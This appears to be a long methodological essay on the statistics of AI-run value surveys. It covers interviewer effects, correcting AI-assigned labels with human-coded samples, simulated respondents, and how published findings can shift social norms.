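Anthropic reported that 18% of respondents in North America and 12% in East Asia were concerned about the governance of AI. If ρ were 0.02 and the biases in the two regions had a correlation of 0.9, the bias alone would give this six-point gap a margin of error of about 4.4 points. At a correlation of 0.8, the margin would be about 6.3 points, larger than the gap. Both correlations are assumptions, but the calculation shows that a comparison across languages can fail even when the interviewer behaves broadly similarly in each language.

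Surveys conducted by human interviewers have the same weakness. Beullens and Loosveldt found that countries differed more in how strongly respondents' answers were related to each other when the analysis didn't account for interviewers. They warn that researchers could mistake such differences for real differences between countries.

A team also can't estimate ρ by treating the 70 languages as separate interviewers. People chose their own language, so Korean and Spanish speakers would differ even if the interviewer had no bias. To estimate the interviewer's effect, a team has to randomly assign people to interviewers.

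### Randomising prompts and models

Randomly assigning respondents to human interviewers is difficult because interviewers can't easily travel across a country for each conversation. An AI study can do it with a few lines of code. The team writes several sets of instructions, chooses several models and randomly assigns each respondent to a combination of model and instructions. Differences in the average answers show how much the choice of interviewer affects them.

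Two findings suggest that varying the instructions would produce visible differences. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* cites research in which changing the instructions dramatically changed an AI interviewer's behaviour and the questions it generated. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made the models' answers more varied. It would help if people who expect different results wrote the instructions, since ten paraphrases by one researcher would probably produce ten similar interviewers.

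The team also needs enough versions. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* examined nine surveys and found that estimates of ρ were unstable with the 30 to 40 interviewers that most of them used. If the biases follow a bell curve, an estimate of the variance between five versions would have a standard error of about 71% of its value, even with unlimited interviews per version. With 40 versions, the standard error would be about 23%. A study of 80,000 people could assign 2,000 to each of 40 versions, which is enough to make the remaining random variation small.

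However, randomising AI interviewers can't detect a bias they all share. If every version draws out 10% more talk about independence, they will agree with each other perfectly. Comparing them reveals only ρ(1 − r), not rρ. With ρ = 0.02, r = 0.6 and five models, a team that counted only the differences between models would report a standard error of about 0.04, when the real one would be about 0.12.

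Using several versions of the interviewer also has drawbacks. Researchers must test each additional version for leading questions, and a worse set of instructions may collect worse answers. If the versions differ in length or tone, some kinds of people will drop out of one version more than another, and the groups will no longer be comparable. A sensible compromise is to use the best version for most people and divide a random minority among the others.

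### Having people do some of the interviews

To find a bias that AI interviewers share, the team needs a different kind of interviewer. It can randomly assign some respondents to a human and compare their average answers with everyone else's. It should assign people only after they have agreed to take part under either arrangement, because otherwise those who dislike talking to strangers would mostly end up with the AI. Ideally, the human interviewers should type in the same chat window, so that any difference in answers comes from the interviewer rather than the medium. The team should also check whether dropout differs between the groups. In the comparison by Guven and colleagues, only people who talked to the AI skipped questions.

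In the illustration, suppose 50 people interview 1,000 of the 80,000 respondents, 20 each, and ρ is 0.02 for the human interviewers too. The variance of the human average is 0.02/50 + 0.98/1,000 = 0.00138, and the random variation in the 79,000 AI interviews adds almost nothing. The standard error of the difference between the AI's average and the human average is therefore about 0.037. For the 22% who were concerned about jobs, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. Using ten interviewers for the same 1,000 interviews would raise the standard error to about 0.055, so it is better to have more interviewers do fewer interviews each.

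If the team corrected the AI's average by subtracting its difference from the human average, the result would just be the human average. On these assumptions, the 1,000 human interviews have an effective sample of about 725 and the 79,000 AI interviews have one of 50, so almost all of the useful information about the overall average would come from the human interviews. But if ρ were 0.001 for the AI, its effective sample would be about 990, and the human interviews would mainly serve as a check.

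The AI interviews are much more useful for small groups. About 2,000 of Anthropic's respondents were in Sub-Saharan Africa, so a random 1,000 from the whole study would include only about 25 of them. Twenty-five human interviews give a standard error of about 0.2. Taking the AI's average for the region and subtracting the difference between AI and human interviews in the whole sample reduces the standard error to about 0.043. This correction works only if the AI's bias is the same in that region as elsewhere, and checking that requires human interviews in the region too. Comparing the AI's bias in two languages to a precision of 0.05 would take about 1,000 human interviews in each. No realistic budget covers all 70 languages, so a team might check the few largest and treat comparisons involving the rest as provisional.

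Human interviewers can also share a bias. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues distinguish variance between interviewers, which ρ measures, from a bias that pushes all of them in the same undesired direction. They cite one study in which respondents claimed higher grades than they had achieved, and another in which Americans were more likely to say that the government should give African Americans more help when an interviewer asked the question. Few studies examine such biases because researchers rarely know the true answer.

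The standard error of 0.037 therefore measures only the uncertainty in the difference between the human and AI interviewers' averages, not how far either average is from the truth. If people want to seem generous to both kinds of interviewer, the two averages could match while both overstate how much people care about others. If people want to seem generous only to human interviewers, subtracting the difference from the AI's results would add the human interviewers' bias to them.

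For this reason, a third random group should answer the same opening questions on a plain form, with no interviewer. The form has weaknesses, such as short answers and no chance to clear up a misunderstanding, but it doesn't praise people or press them for a deeper reason. If all three groups give similar answers, a large shared bias becomes less likely. If the AI group's answers differ from those of the other two, the team should examine the AI's questions first. If all three differ, the team should publish all three figures, because the spread between them measures uncertainty better than a margin of error based on 80,000 people.

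## Checking answers that an AI has classified or predicted

To turn interviews into percentages, someone has to read the transcripts and decide which values each person expressed. In Anthropic's study, Claude did this too. Mistakes at this stage can make a value look more or less common than it is, even if the interviews were neutral.

### From transcripts to percentages

Researchers begin with a codebook, a list of categories with a definition and usually a few examples for each. A coder, human or AI, then labels each transcript with the categories that apply. The researchers publish the percentage of transcripts that have a given label and choose quotations to illustrate it.

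How a codebook divides answers into categories can change the figures a lot. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask American adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Of those adults, 20% raised long-term existential risk, compared with 6.7% of respondents in Anthropic's study. But YouGov's category included AI "being weaponized", while Anthropic counted weapons under malicious use, which 13% of its respondents raised. The questions and the respondents also differed, so the figures don't show that YouGov's respondents were three times as worried about extinction.

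Results also depend on how much of the transcript is classified. Anthropic reported that 26.7% of people were concerned about AI being unreliable, based on answers to its question about how AI could go against their vision. The same report also gives a figure of 37%, from a different classifier that counted anyone who discussed the problem substantively at any point in the interview. Both figures are defensible, but a headline would probably use only one. Cut-offs also affect results. The 67% of people reported to view AI positively are those whose transcripts Claude rated 5 or higher out of 7, so the figure would rise if Claude tended to rate neutral transcripts as 5.

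Quotations can make a category look more reliable than it is. An AI that looks for representative quotations will tend to choose ones that express the idea clearly, so readers won't see the doubtful cases that received the same label. Alongside the chosen quotations, a team could print a few picked at random from each category.

### When one model interviews and classifies

A classifier has to infer what people leave unsaid. Someone who wants to "leave work on time" may be thinking of their children, their health or a second job. A model that tends to associate saving time with family may label this answer as a wish for family time. If the same model conducted the interview, and its questions included one about wanting more time with family, a polite "yes" will seem to support the label, and running the transcript through that model again won't reveal the problem.

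A separate human reader can catch ideas that came from the AI by labelling only those that respondents introduced themselves. In the posted interview with the visual-effects artist, Claude suggested the deeper goal of freeing up mental bandwidth, and the artist agreed. The reader would label the groceries and the calendar, which the artist brought up, but not the deeper goal. This rule will miss some people who agreed because the suggestion was right, so it's best to report the figures with and without answers that only agree with a suggestion.

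The chatbot that Barari and colleagues tested also did both jobs. It assigned categories that human coders rejected and missed many that the coders found. It identified 91% of the coders' categories for people's overall view of the economy, but only 70% for the reasons behind that view and 56% for news sources. A second AI model would be a weaker check than a human, because different models often make the same mistakes.

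YouGov's report on its AI interviews places an AI-generated description of each theme beside a "human analysis". The human analysts interpreted the AI's percentages and sentiment scores rather than labelling the transcripts again, so the comparison can't show how often the AI was wrong. Anthropic's main report gives no error rates for its classifiers either.

### How 10% becomes 17%

Suppose that 10% of people hold some value. A classifier catches 80% of them and correctly rejects 90% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, the results would be:

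| | Labelled as holding the value | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the value | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Don't hold it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The study would report that 17% of people hold the value. The classifier labels 89% of people correctly, yet more than half of those it labels as holding the value don't hold it. The value is uncommon, so mislabeling a small share of the 900 people without it produces more of these labels than correctly labeling most of the 100 people with it.

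The same classifier would understate how many people hold a common value. If 60% of people held it, the study would report 52%. The classifier would also understate change, because a rise from 10% to 20% would appear as a rise from 17% to 24%.

To correct the figure, the team can have people label a random sample of transcripts without seeing the AI's labels. For a sample of 1,000, at ten minutes each, this would take one person about 170 hours. The sample reveals both error rates, and the true share follows from them:

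true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

= (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

The false-positive rate is the share of people without the value whom the classifier labels as having it. A simpler method is to subtract the AI's average error. In the hand-coded sample, the AI would find the value in about 17% of cases and the human coders in about 10%, so the team would subtract seven points from the AI's figure for all the transcripts.

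Both methods can fail when the team compares groups. Suppose the population has two language groups of equal size, and 10% of each group holds the value. The classifier correctly identifies 80% of the people who hold it in both groups, but its false-positive rate is 5% in group A and 15% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI's figure | 12.5% | 21.5% | 17% |
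| After subtracting the average error | 5.5% | 14.5% | 10% |
| After using the average error rates | 3.6% | 16.4% | 10% |

The overall figure is correct, but the difference between the groups is entirely false. Subtracting the same seven points from both groups' figures leaves the nine-point gap unchanged, and applying the formula widens it to almost 13 points. The team would need a hand-coded sample from each group it wants to compare.

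### Errors that depend on who is speaking

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found errors of this kind in the analysis of interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi neighbours, all of them parents, about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of the 2,407 transcripts. Their codebook separated ambitions, such as wanting a child to become a doctor, from aspirations, such as wanting the child to live with dignity. Aspirations are close to what this field calls values.

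The researchers gave ChatGPT and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 a definition of each category and four worked examples. All three models assigned most categories too often. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but in ChatGPT's classifications the ratio was about three to one. Anyone relying on ChatGPT would have greatly underestimated how much religion mattered to these parents.

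The models' errors were also related to characteristics such as refugee status, sex and education. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than their neighbours to express low educational ambitions for their children. With ChatGPT's labels, the difference was reversed and no longer statistically significant.

Ashwin and colleagues got better results from small models trained on the sociologists' labels. These models showed evidence of such bias in only one of 19 categories. The comparison somewhat favours the small models, because they learned from hundreds of interviews labelled by the same people who provided the right answers for the test. But a team needs hand-coded transcripts anyway to find out whether a large model is biased, so training a small model on them may take little extra work.

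ChatGPT and Llama 2 are now old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. Ashwin and colleagues also cover Llama 3 in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, published online in 2025, and still warn of bias. A lower error rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are spread evenly across groups.

Classification errors that vary by region matter more when the difference between regions is small. In Anthropic's study, the classifier found no concerns about AI in 18% of respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 8% in North America. If the true figure were 8% in both regions, the classifier would have had to miss the concerns of about 11% of the Sub-Saharan African respondents who expressed one, and none in North America. That is possible but would be a large failure. The classifier also found that 18% of East Asian respondents worried about losing the ability to think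 for themselves, compared with 16% of all respondents. A false-positive rate about two points higher in East Asia would be enough to produce that gap.

### Conclusions that change with the model and prompt

Researchers also have to choose a model and write its instructions, and different reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They ran 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including the labelling of open-ended answers from the British Election Study, with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one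 reached with human labels.

The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Random labels led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time, so the smallest models were barely better than chance. Labels from GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall risk, showed a difference that wasn't there in 26% of cases and missed a real one in 32%.

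Even a model that scored 96% on a standard measure of labelling performance on one task led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. The risk varied by subject, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for tasks such as classifying ideology, at least with some models. Values seem closer to ideology than to humour, so a team shouldn't assume that its task is low-risk.

Baumann and colleagues also looked at what a dishonest researcher could do. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Chance alone could produce a figure this high, because 18 models and five prompts allowed at least 90 attempts, and 90 independent tests that were each wrong 5% of the time would almost always produce a false finding. Real differences could be reversed in 68% of cases, which is more telling because it would rarely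 happen by chance.

The study counted a conclusion as changed whenever a result crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if the underlying figures were similar, and results close to that threshold were the least reliable. It also had no second team of human coders to show how often people would have reached different conclusions from each other, and GPT-4o is several generations old. Still, the study gives researchers good reason to choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, and to report the results from several alternatives.

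### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a general method for correcting AI labels and calculating how uncertain the corrected figure is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any situation in which predictions are cheap and trustworthy measurements are scarce. For an average or a percentage, it works like the subtraction above:

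corrected figure = average AI label in the large set − average of (AI label − human label) in the hand-coded set

Each label is 1 if the person holds the value and 0 if not. With n hand-coded transcripts and N others, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of the AI's errors / n + variance of the AI's labels / N)

The AI's error on an answer is its label minus the human label. Because N is large, the second term is tiny, and the total depends almost entirely on how much the AI's errors vary from answer to answer. If the AI added the same amount to every answer, its errors would have no variance, and a handful of human labels would be enough to remove them.

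The classifier in the illustration is much less consistent. Suppose people label 1,000 of 80,000 transcripts. Using only the human labels gives 10% with a margin of 1.9 percentage points. Adding the AI's 79,000 labels with the basic method gives a margin of 2.0 points, so the team would have done slightly better to ignore the AI. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by giving the AI's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

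corrected figure = λ × average AI label in the large set + average of (human label − λ × AI label) in the hand-coded set

At λ = 0 the formula uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the basic method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate even if the AI is biased, and that a well-chosen λ makes the result at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the illustration the best λ is about 0.45, which reduces the margin to 1.5 points. The AI's 79,000 labels then add as much precision as about 450 extra hand-coded transcripts would. A classifier that correctly identified 95% of the people with the value and 99% of those without it would reduce the margin to 0.8 points, equivalent to almost 6,000 hand-coded transcripts.

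Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections, which greatly reduced false findings but missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than an uncorrected mixture of human and AI labels. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used AI labels. Inaccurate labels contain little information for a correction to use, and the uncorrected analysis finds more differences partly because it ignores the AI's errors. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) similarly warns that researchers who treat predictions as true labels will plan samples that are too small.

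Prediction-powered inference also requires that the hand-coded transcripts come from the same population as the rest, and that the AI's labels not depend on them. A team that uses 500 hand-coded transcripts to improve its prompt should therefore use a different 500 to correct the results. The corrected figure estimates what the human coders would have found if they had read every transcript. If the coders misunderstand respondents, or if the interviewer influenced the answers, the correction doesn't remove those errors.

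### Simulated respondents

A classifier labels an answer that a person actually gave. Some researchers go further and have an AI predict answers to questions the person never saw. They describe someone to a language model, for example by age, job, country and earlier survey answers, and instruct it to answer as that person would. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on real people's answers.

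A simulated respondent has no values for an interview to change, so a research team could test a hundred versions of a question without influencing anyone. This is useful for finding confusing questions, but it can't establish how people would react to a leading question, because the model might be more or less suggestible than they are.

To judge a simulation's accuracy, researchers need to compare its predictions with answers the same people gave that weren't shown to the model. If 60% of nurses put security above independence, a simulation could get that share right while being wrong about as many as 80% of individual nurses, so matching the average isn't enough. Researchers should also check whether the simulation is more accurate than a simple guess based on age and occupation. They shouldn't expect perfect accuracy, since people's own answers can shift within a month, as they did in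 the Japanese study of remembered values.

A simulation can also understate how much people differ. Suppose it gives every nurse the average nurse's answer, and does the same for every other group. If group membership explains 10% of the variance in how people rate independence, the simulated answers will have only 10% of the real variance, and their standard deviation will be about a third of the true one. The model can draw varied answers at random instead, but this requires an accurate estimate of how much real people vary. The experiments in which most AI models compared time to a river suggest that models may repeat the same few ideas, although metaphors are very different from values.

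*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies prediction-powered inference to simulated answers. Suppose a team's simulation predicts an average rating of 5.4 out of 7 for independence. The team then asks 500 randomly chosen people, whose average rating is 5.0, but the simulation had predicted 5.5 for them. Since the prediction was half a point too high, the team subtracts 0.5 from 5.4 to get a corrected average of 4.9. This corrects the average, but the simulated answers still vary too little. To learn what percentage of people rate independence very low, the team would have to correct that percentage separately.

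The benefit depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. With a very large number of simulated answers and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times the variance from the real answers alone, where r is the correlation between predicted and real answers. Simulating a million people makes an estimate from 1,000 real answers as precise as one from about 1,100 real answers alone if r = 0.3, or about 1,960 if r = 0.7.

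### When people have changed since the training data

A simulation is trained on people's past answers. Suppose 40% of people put security first when researchers collected those answers, but 55% do now. A simulation that closely matched the original survey will still give a figure of 40%. A company that uses it in place of a new survey will conclude that nothing has changed, and may keep designing its products for people's old priorities.

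Correcting the simulation with human answers solves this only if the answers are new. If 1,000 people answer today, the team will find that the simulation is 15 points too low and can correct it. If the team reuses answers from the original survey to save money, the simulation will appear to have no error. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some cases where the two populations differ, such as when one has more old people. But adjusting for age will not show that people of every age have changed their minds.

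The problem is worse when the original answers came from an AI interviewer. If Claude's follow-up questions led more people to mention family, simulated respondents trained on those interviews will also mention family too often. Researchers could then mistake the simulation's agreement with the original study for independent confirmation. Real respondents might have reconsidered since the interview, and could say so if asked again.

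## Publishing findings that can shift norms

Published findings about people's values can change descriptive norms, which are beliefs about what most people do or think. A reader who learns that 67% of people view AI positively may revise their belief about what most people think, and may then change what they do, say or value.

Publishing a finding about people's values could shift norms in at least four ways. Readers may move towards the majority view, either to fit in or because so many people seem unlikely to be wrong. Readers who privately held that view may learn that it is common and start to act on it. Readers who dislike the finding may move away from it. People may also begin to describe themselves in the study's categories. A second survey could show the same rise in support whether readers had changed their minds to join the majority or had only stopped hiding that they already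 agreed with it.

### Learning the neighbourhood average

*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known field experiment on descriptive norms. The researchers read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left messages on their doors. Each message gave the household's recent use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. A random half also got a hand-drawn face, which smiled if they had used less than average and looked sad if they had used more. The table shows average daily use in kilowatt-hours before the first message and in the week after it.

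| Households | Message | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and smiling face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Among households that learned only the average, heavy users used less and light users used more. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so total use across these 143 households hardly changed. Light users who also got a smiling face kept their use about the same. Schultz and colleagues attribute this to injunctive norms, beliefs about what other people approve of.

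The experiment had no group without a message, which makes the rise among light users hard to interpret. Because the researchers sorted households by their earlier use, some regression to the mean would have lowered heavy users' consumption and raised light users' even without a message. This effect should have been the same for light users with and without the smiling face, but the difference between their changes, 0.65, is only about 1.4 standard errors, judging by the reported test statistics. At the later follow-up the difference was 0.88, or about two standard errors, though the researchers had by then excluded 41 households that hadn't stayed consistently above or below average. This is suggestive evidence that seeing only the average can lead people who are doing more than others to relax. The evidence concerns only behaviour, because the researchers didn't ask households how much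 they cared about saving energy.

Norm messages may also do less than this experiment suggests. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of norm messages about health in developed countries. After controlling for publication bias, they concluded that the messages did not improve health behaviours. But few of the trials had checked whether the messages changed what people believed about others, so some messages may have failed because people ignored or doubted them. Flecke told the University of Innsbruck that some interventions had worked and that researchers still need to find out why.

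This is mildly reassuring for a team that studies values, because one published percentage will probably not change many people's habits. It could still change their opinions, which take less effort to change than drinking or exercise.

### Following the majority in a poll

*Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (Rothschild and Malhotra, 2014) tested whether polls change opinions. The researchers asked 234 people from an American online panel how likely they would be, from 0 to 100, to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: reducing troop numbers in Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and funding elections with public money. After some unrelated questions, respondents read that a certain percentage of Americans supported the policy, then answered again. The researchers had picked that percentage at random between 20% and 80%, and revealed the real figures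 at the end.

People who saw a reported figure of 80% ended up 8.1 points more supportive than people who saw 20%, or about 1.4 points for each ten-point rise in the figure. According to the researchers' model, this bandwagon effect was almost 19 points for someone who had started at 50, but hardly moved people who already felt strongly and had started at 0 or 100.

The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for public funding, and only the first was statistically significant. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that the effect was largest for free trade because people were less sure of their views on it and weren't divided by party. That is plausible, but each estimate has a margin of error of more than eight points, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the three issues differ.

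This experiment is closer to values than the electricity experiment, but it still measured attitudes to particular policies, moments after respondents read the poll. People with settled value priorities might resemble the respondents who started near 0 or 100. People who value security and independence almost equally might be easier to sway.

The study *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* found that when participants saw polls, votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average. The extra votes came from both moderately popular and minority options, so publishing a ranking could draw supporters away from less popular views.

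Such averages can hide people who react against the majority. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits", and people who do the same "trackers". In his examples, drivers in traffic jams are all hermits, because each wants the road that others avoid, and depositors in bank runs are all trackers. If a few hermits had moved away from the reported figure while many trackers moved towards it, Rothschild and Malhotra would still have measured a positive effect. A team could look for hermits by checking whether the people who most disliked a finding at the start moved in the opposite direction from everyone else.

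### Discovering that a private view is common

Most people in a group can hold an opinion but keep quiet because they wrongly believe that most others reject it, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found it among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, who attended sessions of 30 with other men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When then given an incentive to guess correctly how many others in their session had agreed, about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

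The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the men who learned the figure chose the app, compared with 23% of those who didn't. The increase came from men who had underestimated support.

Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again. Among those who hadn't learned the figure, 6% said their wife had applied for a job outside the home and 1% said she had been to an interview. Among those who had learned it, 16% and 6% did. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had jobs. Men who had learned the figure also still gave higher estimates than the other men of how many neighbours supported women working.

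This experiment measured behaviour and beliefs about others. Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask the men for their own opinion again, but most had supported women working from the start, so their values probably didn't need to change. Sign-ups also rose by about 11 percentage points among the 65 men who had opposed it, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Even if it is right, those men may have changed their minds or may only have cared what their neighbours would think.

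*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked male and female students at King Saud University the same questions and largely replicated the underestimation. But the pattern was markedly different on questions about how women's work affects the family. So a team that finds a false belief on one question shouldn't assume that people are wrong about related ones.

The Saudi results support the argument that publishing accurate findings does good. People already have beliefs about what others value, and withholding the results leaves the false beliefs in place. In another experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between conducting interviews by phone from home and conducting them in malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls, but the share was 15 percentage points higher among women who first learned that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported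 women working outside the home.

That benefit depends on the published figure being right. Bursztyn and colleagues checked theirs by asking respondents how many statements on a list they supported, but not which ones. Comparing answers to lists with and without the statement about women gave an estimate of 80% support, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly. An older, nationally representative survey had found 77% support among Saudi men. The 67% in Anthropic's study describes only Claude users, so readers who apply it to everyone could replace one false belief with another.

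Even an accurate figure can have unwelcome effects, as the light energy users in San Marcos suggest. This is a reason to think about how to present a finding, but rarely a good reason to withhold it.

### Adopting the study's categories

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a slower process, which he called the looping effect. Experts define a kind of person, people learn the definition and apply it to themselves, and their behaviour changes. The experts then have to revise the definition. One of Hacking's main examples is multiple personality. He argued that publicity about the diagnosis from the 1970s onwards gave unhappy people a way to understand and express their distress. Early patients reported two or three personalities, but later ones reported many more.

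The categories in a study of values could loop in the same way. Anthropic sorted people's hopes for AI into nine groups, such as "life management" and "personal transformation", and invited readers to browse quotations by theme. Someone who wants help with their calendar might recognise themselves under "life management" and use that phrase in the next interview. The category would then seem better supported, even if the person still wanted the same thing and had only learned a new name for it.

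Hacking's evidence is historical, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the label and how much from doctors noticing patients they had missed. A team that interviews people repeatedly could test for looping more directly. It could check whether respondents who have read the first report use its phrases more often than those who haven't, counting only phrases the respondent says before the interviewer does.

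### Forecasts that come true because people read them

If publishing a figure changes opinion, the figure may be out of date as soon as people read it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible because any authoritative forecast changes the economy it describes. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) showed that some price forecast can be published and still be correct. Herbert Simon showed the same for elections, where voters may join the leading side or rally to the underdog.

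Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a short version of the argument in *Performative Prediction*. Let p be the published forecast of the share of people who hold a view, and let R(p) be the share who hold it after people read the forecast. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p.

1. If the team publishes 0, the resulting share can't be lower than 0, so R(0) − 0 is zero or positive.
2. If the team publishes 1, the resulting share can't be higher than 1, so R(1) − 1 is zero or negative.
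3. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, then R(p) − p can't get from positive to negative without passing through zero. At that value of p, the forecast comes true.

A forecast that matches opinion after people have reacted to it is called a stable point. As an invented illustration, suppose that 42% of people hold a view before publication, and that publishing p changes this to:

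R(p) = 0.30 + 0.40p

| Published figure | Share who hold the view afterwards | Error of the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42.0% | 12.0 points too low |
| 42% | 46.8% | 4.8 points too low |
| 50% | 50.0% | None |
| 60% | 54.0% | 6.0 points too high |

A team that publishes the true figure of 42% will seem to have been wrong. If it instead publishes 50%, which is false at the time, the figure will become accurate by changing people's values, and the team will seem to have been right. A team that wants to describe current values should publish 42%, with the dates of the interviews.

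The first row suggests why publishing the true figure would change opinions. If people had believed before publication that only 30% held the view, the formula gives the 42% who actually held it. The illustration therefore describes a population that underestimates support, as in Riyadh. Publishing the true figure raises support because it corrects a false belief. Support would have to be 50% for everyone to know the true figure without anyone's opinion changing.

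This illustration assumes a strong pull, with a slope of 0.40. Rothschild and Malhotra measured a slope of about 0.14. With that slope and the same false belief, publishing the 42% figure would raise support to only 43.6%.

The theorem assumes that people's reactions change continuously with the published figure. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics who consider this assumption so unrealistic that the theorem rarely applies. Suppose that 60% of people support a policy if the published figure is below 50%, but only 40% do if it is 50% or more, because many of them like to back the underdog. No published figure would then match actual support. But such a large jump is probably unusual, because people usually switch at different points, which makes total support change more gradually.

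If readers instead join whichever side is ahead, there may be several stable points. Suppose 40% support the policy when the published figure is below 50%, and 60% support it when the figure is 50% or higher. Either 40% or 60% would then be accurate if published, so the team could not choose between them on accuracy alone.

When people react against a forecast, there can also be a stable point, meaning a forecast that comes true once it is announced, if the reaction is gradual. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a formula in which a confident forecast makes an election closer because supporters of the favourite stay at home. If a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning without a forecast, announcing 90% lowers that chance to about 64% under this formula, while announcing 78% lowers it to almost exactly 78%. The formula is an assumption and doesn't come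 from election data.

Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters would need to know R to find the stable point, including how far people will believe them, and might never learn it. Being right after people react is also a weak test of a forecast's quality. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, for example if half of the events given a 50% chance happen. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can be calibrated in a demanding sense after people have reacted and still have the largest average error of all the forecasts compared.

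### Deciding how to report the findings

An average gives readers a single number to compare themselves with. Suppose half of a population rates the importance of tradition at 2 out of 7 and the other half rates it at 6. The average is 4, a rating that nobody gave, so every reader will seem to differ from the norm. A chart of the full distribution would show each reader that half the population agrees with them. The chart's advantage is likely but untested, because none of the experiments above compared the two formats, and journalists may reduce the chart to one number anyway.

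Whether researchers assign each respondent one main category or several also affects what seems normal. Anthropic put 8.4% of respondents under "learning and growth" as their main hope, but 33% mentioned learning as a benefit somewhere in the interview. A reader who hopes to learn from AI would seem more unusual from the first figure than from the second. Using one main category shows what people put first, which a study of priorities needs, but it also turns the results into a ranking. Counting every mention avoids this, though it gives a passing remark the same weight as a lifelong ambition. A team can report both figures.

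Reporting minority views helps readers with unusual views see that they aren't alone. Schultz and colleagues warn that telling students most of their peers have "four or fewer drinks" at parties makes not drinking at all seem deviant. Adding the percentage who don't drink would be a simple remedy. Anthropic lists concerns raised by as few as 2% of respondents, or about 1,600 people. However, a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate could produce a group that size even if no one raised the concern, so people should check these transcripts before the team reports that the minority exists.

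Stating the uncertainty makes it harder for readers to treat one figure as the norm. If the interviewer correlation were 0.02, as in the earlier illustration, the estimate that 67% view AI positively would have a range of about 54% to 80%. Some readers would take the midpoint, and others would conclude that the researchers know very little. Reporting the range is still more honest than giving only a precise figure, and researchers should put it next to the headline number.

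Delaying publication keeps a study's findings from affecting its follow-up. Anthropic published its results on 18 March 2026 and announced that a study of well-being would start shortly, so participants in the second study could already have read what others said in the first. A delay of a month or two would rarely make findings about values obsolete. During a longer delay, the company would know things about the public that the public doesn't know, and false beliefs would go uncorrected.

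A team can also use the release to measure the effect of publication, much as Bursztyn and colleagues did when they informed half of the men. Anthropic, for example, could email its findings to a random half of the participants and survey both halves a month later, before releasing anything to the press. The survey should ask people what they value and what they think others value. If the halves differ only in their beliefs about others, the findings have changed the perceived norm but not people's own values. This design is also fairer to participants than inventing poll results, since everyone eventually gets the same true figures.

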